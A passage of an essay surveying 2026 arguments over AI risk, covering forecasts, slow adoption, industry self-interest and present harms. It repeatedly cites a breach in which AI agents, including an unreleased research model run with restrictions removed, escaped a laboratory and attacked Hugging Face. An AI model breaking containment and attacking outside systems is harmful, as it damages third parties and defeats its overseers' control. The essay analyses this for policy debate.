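His forecast has also moved, from hundreds or thousands of years in 2015 to "decades away". If preparation takes several decades, people should already have begun, so his forecast no longer supports the old argument against starting. It better supports the argument against a slowdown, because someone who expects human-level AI in 2060 can hope that safety research will catch up without anyone holding AI back.

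Amodei replies that AI can be dangerous before it reaches human level. The agents that broke into Hugging Face fell well short of Ng's definition, and a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that spread across the internet could do enormous damage without being able to do most human jobs. Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months puts the date in 2027. He presents it as a worry, and it assumes that AI keeps accelerating.

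### The wrong kind of machine

The day after the alarm over Coxon's resignation, Newport, who teaches at Georgetown University, wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible. He thinks people are "many, many key technical innovations away", and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. Yann LeCun takes a similar view of language models, and left Meta to found a company working on AI that learns how the physical world behaves.

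This is Ng's argument from 2015, and most academics still accept it, although larger networks have since closed much of the gap he attributed to method. One of Newport's readers replied that the best models had scored under 2 percent on a hard test of reasoning early in 2026 and had solved it by September. Benchmarks are narrow, so solving one is weak evidence about superintelligence. But a critic who says key innovations are missing should be able to name something models will still fail to do in two years, as Yudkowsky asked his panel to do.

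The companies also answer that AI will find the missing innovations. Newport calls this a "rhetorical crutch" that people have relied on since Good wrote in the 1960s. That criticism would have been fair in 2016, when no program could do AI research. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI had started to build its own successors across the industry, including at Anthropic. Helping to build the next language model is far from inventing a new kind of mind, but AI helping to develop better AI is no longer hypothetical, and the dispute is now over how far this will go.

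### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may become far more advanced but still expect its effects to take decades. Hardly anyone had made this argument ten years earlier. They distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and firms, each of which happens at its own pace. A method that works in a laboratory can take years to become a product, and a hospital can take years more to trust that product.

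They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are normal, which doesn't mean that it will matter little. They think that people and organizations will stay in control, that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, and that "superintelligence" is incoherent as people usually describe it. They present this as the median outcome but give no probabilities. For policy, they recommend resilience, meaning defenses that limit harm whatever its source. They argue that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

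Ng had expected the opposite about adoption, predicting in 2016 that job losses would come within a couple of years. So far the evidence favors Narayanan and Kapoor. In a survey of 4,454 chief executives cited by Fast Company, 56 percent said AI had neither raised their revenue nor cut their costs in the past year, and only 12 percent said it had done both.

But the Hugging Face breach is awkward for them because it did not depend on adoption. The more capable of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Adopting software slowly protects hospitals from bad medical software, but it doesn't protect a company on the internet from a model that breaks out of someone else's laboratory. AI companies also adopt their own inventions immediately, and the feedback that worries Amodei takes place inside those companies.

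Yet the breach supports their advice on resilience. With ordinary security, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. The disagreement is over how long such security would keep working against more capable agents, and comparing AI to electricity probably can't settle that.

### Who gains from the alarm?

On September 17, 2026, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of human extinction were "much more science fiction than science". He also accused the industry of stirring up fear to win publicity and shape regulation. In 2023, he had told the Senate forum that large companies wanted rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them and keep newcomers from competing.

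In 2017 he made a similar charge against a small group of researchers. By 2026 the people giving the warnings ran some of the most valuable companies in the world, which makes the suspicion more serious. Constantin, who covered the aftermath of Coxon's resignation, found imitation but no coordination, though companies can share an interest without coordinating.

Coxon answered the charge in his posts, writing that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives and senior researchers tone it down for the press and express it in private. Hinton's silence while he worked at Google is an example. Coxon also gave up his job to make these claims. OpenAI's delays are further evidence that the fear was sincere, since a company that only wanted to look powerful would have had little reason to hold back a finished model while a rival was ahead.

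In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, makes a more careful criticism that still holds. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Limits on the pace of development favor the company in the lead, and Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a good reason to have governments and outsiders set the limits. But neither this point nor Ng's accusation bears on whether there should be limits, because a company can profit from a necessary rule, as seat belt makers do.

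### Present harms, again

Of the objections to AI safety, the complaint that it is a distraction has changed least since 2015. Jerry Kaplan, who had treated dangerous computers as an ordinary engineering problem in 2016, called the public debate "a real clown show" in an interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). He thinks people should attend to near and obvious risks, such as cybersecurity and product liability. He dismisses as nonsense the idea that AI systems will come alive, realize that people are exploiting them and rise up. Like Ng in 2015, he substitutes this idea for the actual safety concern. Russell's answer still applies, because an incomplete objective is enough to make an AI system dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need resentment to do so.

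Franzen, a journalist, worries more about people who use AI to hurt others than about AI that acts on its own. He argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, which contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He also argues, more convincingly, that people would have comparably powerful AI systems on their side. Those systems would help only if developers could make them reliable, which is the task of alignment research.

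It has also become harder to say which harms are the present ones. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act lists cyberattacks and loss of control in a single paragraph of its recitals. The Hugging Face breach was both. Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, attributes the breach to negligence. In his view, OpenAI took a fairly common technology, removed its restrictions and ran it with poor containment because the company believed it was in a race for the future of humanity. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate, hoping that one will get through.

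Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but he still wants somebody to intervene. He argues that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not stop AI progress in general, because much useful AI has little to do with giant language models. He and Amodei disagree about nearly everything that Ng and Russell disagreed about, but both want the leading laboratories to be more careful than they were in the summer of 2026.
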